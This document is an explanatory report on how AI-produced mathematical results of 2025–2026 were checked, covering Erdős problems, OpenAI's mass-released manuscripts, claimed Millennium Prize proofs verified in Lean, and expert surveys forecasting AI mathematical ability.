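Open problems have no known proof to compare an AI's proof with, and it can be hard to establish that a problem is open. Many AI results concern questions that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős scattered through papers and letters until his death in 1996. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, collects them on a website, which listed 565 solved and 652 open problems when Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* appeared.

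In October 2025, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck posted that GPT-5 Pro had "solved" problem 339 by finding that someone had solved it 20 years before. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, the mathematician Mark Sellke then wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems listed as open. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, described this as GPT-5 finding solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* quotes Bloom's reply that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found papers he had missed, which is useful work, but it had produced no new proofs. Weil's post soon disappeared.

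The same thing happened to two enthusiasts in their early twenties, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price. On Christmas morning they announced that a model had solved problem 333. A few hours later, another user of the site pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. In January 2026 they used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728, and this time nobody could find an earlier proof. Aristotle, a tool from the startup Harmonic, verified the logic.

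Checking the proof more carefully would not have revealed the mistake in the claim about problem 333, because Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from the axioms but not that it is new.

Successes like problem 728 also come from people who try many problems and announce the ones that work. Barreto and Price went through batches of them, and found that the model did better if they hid from it that the problem was open. To estimate a success rate we need tests that count the failures as well:

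| Test | Problems tried | New solutions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind-led team using Gemini, January 2026 | 700 | 4 | 0.6% |
| DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, May 2026 | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra on Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős set, with a fixed budget | 68 | 2 | 2.9% |

The January team also found forgotten solutions to nine other problems, so most of the problems it could close had already been solved. The three rates come from different sets of problems, so they don't form a trend. AlphaProof Nexus, for example, tried only problems that already had formal statements. Lists of open problems also tend to get harder as people remove the solved ones.

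DeepMind put the cost of the nine proofs at a few hundred dollars per problem. If this means per problem tried, each proof would have cost over $10,000, since there were about 39 attempts for every solution. That is still modest for a result that a mathematician might spend months on.

A low success rate can still include important results. OpenAI found its disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture in May 2026 while testing a general-purpose model on a collection of Erdős problems. Erdős conjectured that the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart among *n* points in the plane grows only slightly faster than *n*. The model found arrangements with about *n*^(1+δ) such pairs for some fixed δ above zero. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, Will Sawin later showed that δ can be 0.014. For a million points, *n*^0.014 is only about 1.2, but it grows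 without limit as *n* does, fast enough to refute the conjecture.

The checking was unusually thorough. Before the announcement, OpenAI sent the proof to outside mathematicians, and nine of them wrote a companion paper that explained and simplified it. One of the nine, Tim Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended the proof to one of the field's top journals without hesitation. We can be confident in this proof, but we can't use it to estimate how often the model succeeds, because OpenAI's announcement focused on a single spectacular result.

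### Ten results for about $2,000

On August 1, 2026, OpenAI announced ten results by an early version of Astra. They include new limits on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space and a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture, which concerns how much of a group's structure is preserved in an associated algebra. Quartz (2026) reports that the manuscript is 249 pages long and that each problem had been open for at least ten years.

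OpenAI put the cost of the "total number of tokens" used to find all ten solutions at roughly $2,000, an average of about $200 each. Simon Willison's blog instead gives the cost as less than $2,000 for each problem. OpenAI's figure covers only the search, not preparing the manuscripts or formalizing the proofs, and nothing in the wording suggests that it includes problems the model failed to solve. As Willison points out, OpenAI didn't say how many of those there were. If it had tried 100 problems at $200 each to get ten solutions, each solution would have cost $2,000.

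All ten results have Lean proofs, and the code contains no `sorry`. This is strong evidence for Quartz's conclusion that every step is fully verified, but a full check also requires inspecting the axioms and comparing the formal statements with the original problems. The repository lists its review status as "agent-reviewed", so the only reviewers on record at release were AI agents.

Complaints about credit for earlier work soon followed. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reported that some mathematicians objected to the company's approach, and Miller (2026), in *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?*, criticized its citations. Failing to credit earlier work is a serious fault in a paper, and First Proof's referees found similar problems, but it doesn't affect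 whether a theorem is true.

### The 722 manuscripts

The October 6 release was much larger. OpenAI had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, and the 722 manuscripts cover the 372 on which it claimed a result worth publishing. They include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the company claims to have solved 63% of the 372 problems fully and special cases of another 27%. That makes about 234 claimed full solutions, or 6% of the problems posed. The 372 problems with any claimed result make up 9%.

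These results are claims, and OpenAI did most of the checking itself. The company consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians about how to release the work, but the group has not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

About 42% of the main results have complete Lean proofs, and DeMillo and Lipton put the number of machine-verified papers at 162. These figures roughly agree if the 42% refers to the 372 problems (156) rather than the 722 manuscripts (about 300). So perhaps less than a quarter of the manuscripts have their own Lean proof. According to Leech and colleagues, nobody had confirmed as of October 10 that the formal statements match the original problems.

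The other results, a little over 200, rest on written proofs. OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data and warned that results without a formal proof might contain errors, and some did. Besides withdrawing the three manuscripts affected by a sign error, OpenAI revised 14 others to repair proofs, correct statements or clarify assumptions, according to Retraction Watch, which tracks corrections in science. Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found it, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

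Three of the 722 manuscripts (0.4%) were withdrawn, but that is only a minimum for the number of errors, because mathematicians hadn't had time to read them all. Some are also hard to read. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University told Scientific American that he would probably have deleted some of them had a stranger emailed them to him. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who tried to read the paper on one of his favorite problems and found it unintelligible.

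Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expects errors, possibly serious, in some of those without a Lean proof. That seems reasonable, but it is hard to do better than guess, because how many are correct depends on how OpenAI separated good proofs from bad ones.

The share of published results that are wrong depends heavily on how many wrong proofs get through screening. Setting aside the 156 results with Lean proofs leaves 3,844 problems and 216 published results. If the model wrote a purported proof for every one of these problems, and OpenAI's screening let through all the correct proofs and 2% of the wrong ones, about 74 of the 216 results would be wrong, or one in three. If the screening let through only 0.2% of the wrong proofs, about 7 would be wrong, or one in thirty. Screening can look excellent at either rate, and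 we can't tell from the published results which rate is closer to the truth.

Sutherland has asked OpenAI to release the thousands of problems that the model didn't solve. If the company also released the wrong proofs that its screening caught, other researchers could test how well such screening works and see which areas of mathematics the model is weak in.

The list of failures would also show what the 4,000 problems were. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of the questions were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that the model may have generated them. OpenAI didn't answer the magazine's question about this. A success rate on questions a model chooses would mean something very different from a success rate on Bloom's list. Leech and colleagues note that an earlier OpenAI announcement implied a success rate of 45%, about five times the rate in October.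 Without both sets of problems, we can't tell how much of that gap comes from the choice of questions.

Outsiders can't rerun the tests because the model isn't public. OpenAI published its prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the results.

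## How proofs announced for three Millennium Prize problems have been checked

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a solution to each of seven open problems, the Millennium Prize problems. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI announced results on two of them, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of a third. How much outsiders could check depended mainly on what came with each announcement.

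| Problem | Announcement | Released with it | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes | OpenAI, September 8 | A paper and a Lean proof | The theorem, by running proof checkers; the paper, only by reading it |
| Yang–Mills | OpenAI, October 26 | No proof | Nothing |
| Riemann Hypothesis | Alpöge, November 20 | A Lean proof and a four-page note | The theorem, by running proof checkers; there was no full paper to read |

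### A Navier–Stokes theorem and a paper that doesn't match it

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of a fluid with velocity *u* and pressure *p*:

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u* · ∇)*u* = *ν*Δ*u* − ∇*p* + *f*, with div *u* = 0

Here *ν* is the fluid's viscosity (its internal friction), *f* is an external force, and div *u* = 0 means that the fluid keeps its volume. The prize problem asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth. OpenAI announced a proof that it doesn't, because a suitable external force can make the velocity grow without limit in a finite time (called blow-up).

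Mathematicians have debated whether this answers the original question, according to Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*. The force is a likely point of dispute. The Clay Institute's official description accepts a blow-up under a force as a solution, but requires the force to be smooth, because blow-up would be easy to arrange if the force could become infinite. Such a solution wouldn't tell us whether a fluid can blow up with no force acting on it, which is arguably the more interesting question. OpenAI also announced a blow-up without any force, but for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity.

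The company used an unreleased model and about 10,000 agents working in parallel. The search took 88 hours, and writing the proof in Lean took another 17. If every agent ran for the whole search, the total was about 100 years of agent time. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* gives a reported cost of $15 million, compared with the roughly $2,000 that OpenAI gave for its ten results in August.

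The result builds on a research program that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa started. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), hours before OpenAI's announcement the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster posted about the progress he and Alpöge had made on that program, and about his interactions with OpenAI. Buckmaster said he had Lean-verified proofs of the three results he was making public. He held back a fourth, a blow-up for a version of Navier–Stokes with weaker friction, because Lean hadn't finished checking it.

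OpenAI's own Lean proof runs to hundreds of thousands of lines. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, told Superinteressante that community members ran it through checkers they had built themselves, and that it passed. This is good evidence for the theorem, but Bastounis and colleagues found that the Lean proof doesn't follow the paper.

Their clearest example is Lemma 8.6 of the paper. It concerns functions *F*(*y*₁, *y*₂) that repeat with period 1 in both directions and have an average of 0. The proof has to solve the equation

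(√2 − 1) ∂*φ*/∂*y*₁ + ∂*φ*/∂*y*₂ = *F*

for *φ*, and it has to show that *φ* isn't much rougher than *F*. We can write *F* as a sum of waves, one for each pair of whole numbers *k* = (*k*₁, *k*₂). Solving the equation divides the size of each wave by a constant times (√2 − 1)*k*₁ + *k*₂. This number is never 0 for the waves in *F*, but it can be small. For *k* = (12, −5) it is about −0.03, and dividing by it makes the wave about 34 times larger. In general, the division enlarges a wave by at most a constant times |*k*|, the length of *k*.

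The paper bounds *m* derivatives of *φ* using *m* + 4 derivatives of *F*. If *F* has that many bounded derivatives, its waves shrink at least as fast as 1/|*k*|^(*m*+4). Taking *m* derivatives of *φ* multiplies them by |*k*|^*m*, and the division adds another factor of |*k*|, which leaves 1/|*k*|³. There are roughly *r* pairs *k* at distance *r* from zero, so the total is about the sum of *r* × 1/*r*³ = 1/*r*² over all *r*, which is finite.

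The closest theorem in the Lean code requires *F* to have *m* + 5 derivatives. It relies on a general lemma about the sizes of waves that requires terms as small as 1/|*k*|⁴, which takes one more derivative. The Lean theorem is therefore true but weaker than the one in the paper.

This mismatch looks harmless, because the calculation above supports the paper's version and *F* is smooth, so it has as many derivatives as either version requires. But if a later step in the paper needs the bound with exactly four extra derivatives, the Lean proof doesn't verify that step.

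The paper and the Lean proof also differ in how they prove uniqueness. A solution that blows up isn't enough for a counterexample, because a different solution with the same starting flow and force might stay smooth. The paper therefore proves that two such solutions have the same velocity. One step bounds the effect of pressure near the edge of a large ball. The paper's bound depends on a single measure of the difference between the two solutions, while Lean's also depends on how steeply that difference varies. The paper cites a theorem from the literature to prove its bound, while the Lean proof uses a simpler fact, possibly because that was easier to formalize.

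Bastounis and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra compare the paper with the Lean code at both places. After they told it which result to examine, it described each mismatch in just over three minutes. Models may therefore help find such mismatches, but if a model finds none, that is weak evidence that a paper and its Lean code agree.

None of this undermines the Lean theorem. Anders Hansen, who led the study, thinks the code does contain a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two different proofs. If so, Lean has checked one, and the one mathematicians are trying to read still needs ordinary refereeing.

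### A Yang–Mills proof that OpenAI kept private

Yang–Mills theory underlies much of modern particle physics. The prize problem asks for a proof that the theory exists, meaning that it can be constructed rigorously, and that it has a mass gap, meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI claimed that its model had proved existence. The claim, as Hindustan Times describes it, therefore covers only part of the problem.

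OpenAI gave the 1,147-page proof to a "shepherding committee" of five physicists instead of releasing it. The physicists said they "would like to be convinced that it is correct" before releasing it. On the same day, the company released its model's work on two other problems: a proof of the Kakeya conjecture (about the space needed to turn an infinitely thin needle) in any number of dimensions and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (about how fast algorithms can be).

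Waiting was reasonable in that mathematicians had complained about the work that OpenAI's 722 manuscripts left them, and a wrong proof of 1,147 pages could waste months of their time. But three days after the announcement, many attendees at a meeting at the Royal Society in London criticized the laboratories' secrecy, which mathematicians say makes needless errors more likely and can create an illusion of progress. Outside experts helped to expose OpenAI's wrong answer in First Proof, which supports this criticism. Five readers are also few for a proof of this length, given that twelve referees gave up on the Kepler proof.

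A Lean proof would help for Yang–Mills, but less than for the other two problems. The Riemann Hypothesis is much easier to state in Lean than the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which first requires somebody to define a quantum field theory and experts to agree that the definition is right.

### What Alpöge released

The Riemann zeta function is the sum 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + …, where *s* is a complex number. The sum is finite only when the real part of *s* is above 1, but mathematicians have a standard way to extend the function to other values. The extended function is 0 at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that every other zero has real part 1/2. The positions of these zeros determine how much the number of primes up to a given size can differ from mathematicians' estimates.

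Anthropic had in August 2026 published a smaller result that Claude found while trying to prove the hypothesis. That release was fairly conventional. Claude wrote a paper, Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman examined it, and a Lean version passed Comparator's isolated check.

The November release had no such paper. Alpöge posted a four-page note listing 20 dated steps between October 6 and November 16. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), he also posted 14 compressed archives with 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files. In the note, he wrote that he had chosen the research direction, and he credited Claude with important ideas, especially near the end. One was how long to make a chain of "theta lifts", which turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he also admitted he had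 a limited mastery of some of the mathematics in his proof.

He said the written argument was more than 250,000 pages long, and many news reports repeated the figure. On November 23 he said the figure had been a joke and apologized, according to *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The Lean code is real, however, and the checks don't depend on how many pages it would fill.

### Checking 17 million lines in a weekend

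Eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who has long promoted Lean, published four questions to ask about any proof said to be verified in Lean, and all four soon had answers. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* lists the questions: Is the statement the right one? Does the code compile? Does it prove exactly that statement? Does it exploit a flaw in Lean?

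Dozens of people compiled the files. Xataka's *Han resuelto la conjetura de Riemann, uno de los mayores problemas matemáticos* reports that they all obtained the same exported proof, a file of 61,570,595,788 bytes. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who kept a public log of the checks, repeated the build on a machine without a network connection and got an identical file. These builds show that everyone was checking the same proof and that it didn't depend on anything on Alpöge's computer, but they don't show that the proof is correct.

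Judging the statement was unusually easy, because Alpöge used one that was already in Mathlib. In essence it reads:

```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1), s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, if the zeta function is 0 at a complex number *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. The statement excludes 1 because the zeta function goes to infinity there, but Lean's functions need a value everywhere.

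The definition of `riemannZeta` takes much more code, so it could hide a mistake. But more than a year earlier, *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described the project that formalized this function and the hypothesis, so nobody wrote the statement to suit Alpöge's proof. The project also proved Dirichlet's theorem about primes, which shows, for example, that infinitely many of them leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. A badly wrong definition would probably have caused trouble in that proof.

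Sutherland looked for such mistakes in another way, by testing whether the new proof also yields statements known to be equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis. Some of these statements concern the number of primes and don't mention the zeta function, so if one of them follows from the Lean theorem, the theorem's definition of the function is very likely right. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* later reported that people had machine-checked some of the proof's consequences for the distribution of primes.

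Two comparison tools then confirmed that the code proves Mathlib's statement and not a weakened copy of it. They also confirmed four other target theorems, including versions of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis that make the same kind of claim about a larger family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. These are series such as 1 − 1/3^*s* + 1/5^*s* − 1/7^*s* + …, where the signs or weights follow a repeating pattern. The proof doesn't cover the many other L-functions that mathematicians study. All five theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

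Buzzard's last question, about flaws in Lean, needed the most caution after the kernel bugs of the summer. Several programs therefore rechecked the exported proof, which contains no code that could interfere with them:

- Nanoda accepted it in 27 minutes and 42 seconds, running 80 threads.
- Con-leche, a newer checker, accepted it in 3 minutes and 15 seconds.
- Lean4lean accepted all 175,187 modules. Five hit a limit on the number of computing steps at first, but passed after Sutherland raised it.
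- Lean's official kernel accepted every module separately. On November 22, its check of the whole export was still running, according to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026).

The result from con-leche is especially valuable. According to the joint statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities, quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), con-leche and another checker, con-ron, have formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof. Bugs like those behind the Collatz "disproof" are therefore much less likely to make them accept one.

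The communities issued their statement on November 21, the day after the announcement, with the backing of Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative. They expressed "full confidence" in the proof and certified both the statement and the proof. They could certify 17 million lines in a day because the number of lines mostly affects how much computing the check needs, and the statement that people had to read was very short. *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo later repeated the checks and found no errors.

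### A version about 150 times shorter

On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released two shorter versions of the proof. The compact version has about 113,000 lines in total and the more readable one about 477,000, according to HeadTopics' *Riemann hypothesis*. The original had 17.4 million, so the compact version is about 150 times shorter. Without comments and blank lines, the compact version has about 76,000 lines and the original roughly 15 million, a nearly 200-fold difference.

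Volunteers had already tried to trim the original in a project called rh-trim, described in ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*. They found that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of the proof. The rest builds the tools that argument needs, many of them from established theories that Mathlib doesn't yet include. When the volunteers automatically removed everything that the main theorems didn't use, the code shrank by at most 8%, and the trimmed version never compiled. The main theorems therefore used almost all of the original code, even though much of it was unnecessary.

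Sernau and Claude replaced definitions with their full contents, which turned the proof into one long chain of steps. They looked for simplifications across the whole chain and then grouped the steps into definitions again. This revealed repetitions they could not see when looking at one file at a time. Some parts needed entirely new arguments. Claude wrote all the new code and its documentation, while people supplied direction and suggestions.

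Rewriting a proof this heavily would normally risk introducing errors, but in Lean the kernel checks the result, so the extent of the rewriting doesn't matter. The compact version proves the same five theorems and passed Comparator, nanoda, con-leche and con-ron. It is also much more convenient to check, because it compiles in one to two hours on an ordinary 12-core computer that already has a compiled copy of Mathlib, whereas the original took 21 hours on a powerful cloud machine.

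The shorter version also makes a hidden exploit less likely. A false step is much harder to hide in 76,000 lines than in 15 million, and a trick that relied on an obscure feature of the original files would have had to survive a thorough rewrite. The shorter version isn't fully independent evidence, since the same company and model produced both.

### What mathematicians understand so far

No mathematician had read all of the shorter code when Sernau released it. The main attempt to explain the ideas is Rubinstein's, written with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini. A 265-page draft of November 22 still lacked readable proofs of several intermediate results. He has also set out the basic argument in 15 steps, which Root.cz summarizes. The argument connects the distribution of primes with elliptic curves (a type of curve central to modern number theory) and theta functions (highly symmetric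 infinite sums).

A central idea of the proof is to construct objects that are highly divisible but can't be very large. In the simplest case, a whole number that is divisible by 1,000 and smaller than 1,000 in size must be 0. The proof uses a far more elaborate conflict between divisibility and size to obtain estimates with the exponent 1/2, the same 1/2 that appears in the hypothesis.

The rh-lean-roadmap project and the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki have also each published an attempt at a full written proof, of 1,687 and 1,155 pages respectively. AI did much of the work on both, and neither has had a complete, independent human review. The problem that Bastounis and colleagues found with Navier–Stokes could therefore arise here in reverse. They point out that anyone who translates a Lean proof back into ordinary language also needs to check that the two agree. These texts should be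 useful guides, but mathematicians shouldn't cite a lemma from them unless they have found it in the Lean code or proved it themselves.

On November 29, the startup Axiom announced an extension of the result to the Dedekind zeta functions of two families of number systems that contain the ordinary fractions. An independent check the next day confirmed that its Lean code compiles and uses only the three additional axioms that Axiom had declared. Each axiom is meant to express a theorem from the literature. Unlike Alpöge's result, Axiom's remains conditional on these axioms until people confirm that they match the theorems.

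### Whether a checked proof is enough

ENTER.CO reports that Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, called the formalized proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" and added that no human understands it yet. Few people seem to dispute either point. The disagreement is mostly about how much the lack of human understanding matters.

None of Buzzard's four questions is about whether a person has followed the argument. He has seen how quickly machine proofs are improving. According to de Moura, Buzzard had a five-year project to put Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean and laughed in April when people asked whether AI would help, but AI did the job months later. De Moura also says that when people write to Terence Tao, one of the world's best-known mathematicians, claiming to have proved a conjecture, he now tells them to check it in Lean first. Tao can make this a condition for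 getting his attention and still think that people should read the proof afterwards.

De Moura believes that people still distrust the Navier–Stokes proof more because of ethical concerns, such as accusations that AI companies waste water and steal data, than because of doubts about Lean. But there are also objections about mathematics itself. A group calling itself the Association for Human Mathematics published a protest questioning whether such work should count as progress for the discipline. Other researchers replied that the group was protecting the profession from a new way of doing mathematics.

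The AI developers don't argue that understanding is unnecessary. Alpöge wrote that he was presenting a complete argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics", and that he intends to study, simplify and explain it. The Lean and Mathlib communities also said they look forward to work explaining the new ideas. For Yang–Mills, OpenAI instead requires that experts be satisfied before anyone else can see the proof.

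Much of this disagreement goes away if we ask what people want to use a proof for. Hundreds of theorems assume the Riemann Hypothesis. To remove that assumption, mathematicians only need to know that the hypothesis is true, and the machine checks are better evidence of that than most human refereeing. After four years of checking the Kepler proof, its referees were only 99% certain it was correct. Sutherland told Scientific American that the chance of something being wrong with the Riemann proof was about zero, Xataka reports.

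To borrow a proof's method, mathematicians have to know why its steps work. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile told Scientific American that a proof that was both correct and understood would complete a dictionary between branches of mathematics, "something like a Rosetta Stone". Checking a proof in Lean doesn't provide that understanding, or show which of the new tools are worth learning or where else they apply.

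When a statement is complicated, understanding the proof also helps establish correctness. Experts can read the Lean statement of the Riemann Hypothesis in a few minutes, so they hardly need to understand the proof to trust the result. A claim that Yang–Mills theory exists would depend on many new definitions, and following the argument would be one of the best ways to check that those definitions mean what they should.

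The Clay Institute requires that a solution appear in a qualifying outlet, that at least two years pass after publication, and that mathematicians generally accept it, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. Lean files on a personal website probably don't qualify as publication, so somebody still has to write a paper. On November 22, the institute's website still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved, according to menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann*. Even if a qualifying paper appeared immediately, the institute couldn't consider a prize before late 2028.

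## Forecasts by surveys, panels and prediction platforms

Since at least 2016, researchers have asked AI experts when AI will match expert mathematicians. Many of the dates the experts gave now look decades too late, but how late depends on what counts as matching an expert.

### What matching an expert could mean

An Olympiad gold medal or a top Putnam score is easy to check, but it requires only short proofs of known results. A theorem fit for a leading journal has to be new and interesting. A Millennium Prize problem is harder than most journal theorems, but someone else has already chosen and stated the question. Mathematicians also have to choose questions, invent definitions and build theories.

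Kontorovich (2023), in *Notes on a Path to AI Assistance in Mathematical Reasoning*, distinguished several ways AI might succeed. AI might produce a million-line, incomprehensible proof of the Riemann Hypothesis or a beautiful one that people can follow. It might also develop its own definitions and theorems, far beyond what people can understand. Of these, Alpöge's 17 million lines of Lean are closest to the incomprehensible proof.

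*The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, describing an imagined oracle that settles statements but can't make definitions. Such an oracle could win every contest and solve every Millennium problem, but someone would still have to decide what to ask it. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) uses a historical example to show why the difference between settling statements and making definitions matters. Niels Abel proved that no general formula of the usual kind solves equations of degree five, and mathematicians have largely forgotten his proof, while the theory Évariste Galois built around the same question transformed algebra.

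*From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a test for theory building that Peter Sarnak proposed. A prover would have to prove or disprove the Ramanujan conjecture from its elementary statement, without access to outside data or theory. The conjecture is that certain whole numbers τ(*p*), one for each prime *p*, are at most 2*p*^(11/2) in size. The known proof relies on deep results from algebraic geometry, so a prover would probably have to invent something comparable.

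The claim that AI can do research mathematics can be ambiguous even when the task is exact. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) writes the claim as a template, with blanks for the task, the field, the expense, the human supervision and the success rate. Two people who disagree about the claim may just have filled in the blanks differently.

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, asked AI researchers about several of these standards in October 2023. The table is based on the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024).

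| What AI would have to do | Year by which respondents gave it a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| Match the best Putnam contestants | 2033 or earlier |
| Prove theorems fit for top journals | 2045 |
| Do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| Solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium problem | 2050 |
| Do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |

The Millennium problem can come after "every task" without contradiction, since a machine could outperform every mathematician and still fail to solve a problem that none of them has solved. The 69-year gap between "every task" and "every occupation" is much harder to defend, and Grace and colleagues don't know what causes it. They didn't ask when AI could replace mathematicians, but they did ask respondents to name one of the last occupations that AI would automate. The most common category, with 91 answers,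 was "Computer and Mathematical", which also includes programmers.

### How groups make a forecast, and how to score one

AI Impacts asks each respondent for three estimates. Half of the respondents estimate how many years it will take for the chance of an event to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The others estimate how likely the event is within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's answers, averages the curves, and reports the year in which the average reaches 50%. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging require judgment.

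The two ways of asking give different answers, although they should give the same one. For "every task" in 2023, the 50% date was 17 years away among people who named years and 34 years away among people who named probabilities.

The result also depends on how the answers are combined. If five forecasters give an event a chance of 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 90%, their median is 20% and their mean is 35%. With dates, a single extreme answer can greatly shift the mean. A table in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) lists 18 answers about the Putnam, apparently from AI Impacts' 2016 survey. The median respondent gave AI an even chance of success within 35 years, but the mean answer was about 105 years. The longest answer, 1,000 years, contributes 56 years to that mean.

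Forecasters often score a probability after the event with the Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. A forecast of 10% scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it doesn't. The score rewards honesty, because someone who believes the chance is 10% expects an average score of 0.09 from forecasting 10% and 0.13 from forecasting 30%.

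One event tells us little about a forecaster, even when the score is as bad as 0.81. Suppose someone gives ten events a 10% chance each and one of them happens, which matches the forecasts. They score 0.81 on that event but average 0.09 over all ten. Someone who gave all ten a 90% chance would score 0.01 on the event that happened but average 0.73. Several events are better evidence only if they are reasonably independent, and contest scores and research results depend on many of the same advances in AI.

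Scoring long-range forecasts early also mainly reveals which ones were too late. By 2026, we can find out that a forecast of 2045 was too late if the event has already happened, but we can't find out that it was too early. The Forecasting Research Institute faced a similar limit in September 2025, when it reviewed the near-term accuracy of its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament because nobody can score the longer-range forecasts yet.

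### AI Impacts' surveys from 2016 to 2024

AI Impacts has run its survey four times, each time writing to researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences or, from 2023, in one leading journal.

| Survey | Researchers | 50% date for "every task" |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |
| 2024, published in September 2026 | 1,580 | 2042 |

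*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that 21% of the researchers contacted for its 2016 survey responded. The response rate was 15% in 2023. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) puts it at about 10% in the latest round and adds that the sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies.

Respondents had to say when each task would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. The journal version of the 2023 paper, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, gives the full wording of the three mathematical tasks:

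- On the Putnam, AI should "perform as well as the best human entrants".
- On theorems, it should "routinely and autonomously" prove results publishable in today's top journals, and come up with the theorems itself.
- On open problems, it should take a list of long-standing ones, such as the Millennium Prize problems, and solve one "without more input from humans". AI Impacts added this task in 2023.

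The table compares the forecasts with what has happened. The 2016 column uses the medians from *Forecasting AI Progress*, which are based on only 18 and 16 answers. In 2023, each task received about 250 answers.

| Task | 2016 | 2023 | Outcome | Size of the miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam | 2051 | 2033 or earlier | Late 2025 | About 26 years, then at most 8 |
| Journal theorems | 2066 | 2045 | Disputable in 2026 | Up to 40 years, then up to 19 |
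| Long-standing problem | Not asked | 2050 | Disputable in 2026 | Up to 24 years |

The Putnam result is the clearest. AxiomProver solved the whole December 2025 exam, though not all of it within the time limit, and DeepSeekMath-V2 had already beaten the best human score on the previous year's exam. This outcome was within the range of opinion in 2016, when a quarter of respondents gave AI an even chance of success within about 11 years, or by about 2027.

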